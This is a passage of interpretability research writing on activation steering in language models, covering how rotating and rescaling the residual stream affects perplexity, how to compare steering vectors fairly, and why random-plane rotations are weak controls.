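Smaller writes could help for two reasons. Rotating a perpendicular stream to a score of 0.7 shrinks its other content to 71% of its size, so later writes of unchanged size are 1.4 times as large relative to that content as they would be without steering. Later layers also compute their writes from inputs unlike those in training, so some writes may do harm. At a score of 0.1 neither problem is serious, and making useful writes relatively smaller should hurt slightly. The table fits this, since perplexity at that score is slightly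 higher at 1.2 than at 1.0.

An experiment could separate the explanations by rotating the stream, multiplying its norm by 1.2, and also multiplying everything the later layers write at the steered positions by 1.2. The stream would then be 1.2 times as long as in the run with $b = 1.0$ but point in the same direction at every later layer. If length itself provides capacity, the improvement in perplexity should remain. If the relative size of later writes is responsible, the output should match that of the run with $b = 1.0$.

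The architecture makes the second outcome much more likely, because only the small constant $\epsilon$ in each normalization could make those two runs differ. "Capacity" can therefore only mean how well the existing content withstands later writes.

It would remain unclear which of the two reasons matters more. If later writes are too large relative to the original content, perplexity should be lowest near $b = 1/\sqrt{1-q^2}$ for a stream that starts perpendicular to the steering direction, which gives 1.15 at a score of 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. If the writes are themselves harmful, perplexity should keep falling as $b$ increases beyond those values, at least until the model loses too much of what its last layers compute. The sweep stopped at $b = 1.2$, which was the best setting at both scores. At a score of 0.5, perplexity was still falling between 1.1 and 1.2, which is weak evidence that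 the writes are harmful.

### Comparing two steering vectors fairly

Two steering vectors added at the same coefficient can turn the stream by different angles and leave it with different norms, even when both vectors have unit length. A larger effect from one vector therefore doesn't show that it matters more to the model, though researchers often draw that conclusion. The table shows how a coefficient of 100 changes a stream of length 100, depending on the cosine between the vector and the stream before steering.

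| Cosine before steering | Cosine after | Angle turned | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 60° | 100 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 45° | 141 |
| +0.5 | 0.87 | 30° | 173 |

The vector that starts at −0.5 turns the stream twice as far as the one that starts at +0.5. If it also changes behavior more, the larger turn may be the reason, rather than anything special about the concept. The lengths also differ, so later writes have less effect in the last row than in the first.

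With rotation, the experimenter can match the length exactly but must choose whether to match the final score or the angle of rotation. Rotating both streams to a score of 0.7 turns the one that starts at −0.5 by 74° and the one that starts at +0.5 by 14°. Rotating both by the same angle leaves them at different scores. Matching the angle is better for claims about how sensitive the model is to a change along each direction, while matching the score is better for claims about what happens when each concept is present to the same degree.

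Intervention sizes also have to match on the test texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) calibrated a gated rotation on neutral sentences so that every direction had the same intervention budget. On the task texts, some directions received a larger intervention than the ordinary difference of averages did, which favored them in the comparison. The paper warns against interpreting those results on their own.

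The rest of the stream can still change when the score and the length are matched. Aparin and Gaintseva held both fixed and rotated the remaining content $p$ by 0.2 radians, about 11°, toward other directions. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by more when they rotated $p$ toward directions along which the activations vary most.

Random directions are a common control for steering. Vu and Nguyen found that rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. But when the residual stream has 4,000 entries, the projection of its vector onto a random plane typically has only about 2% of the vector's length, so even a 180° rotation in that plane barely changes the vector. A fairer control would rotate the whole vector toward a random direction by the same angle as the real steering vector does, and give it the same final length.
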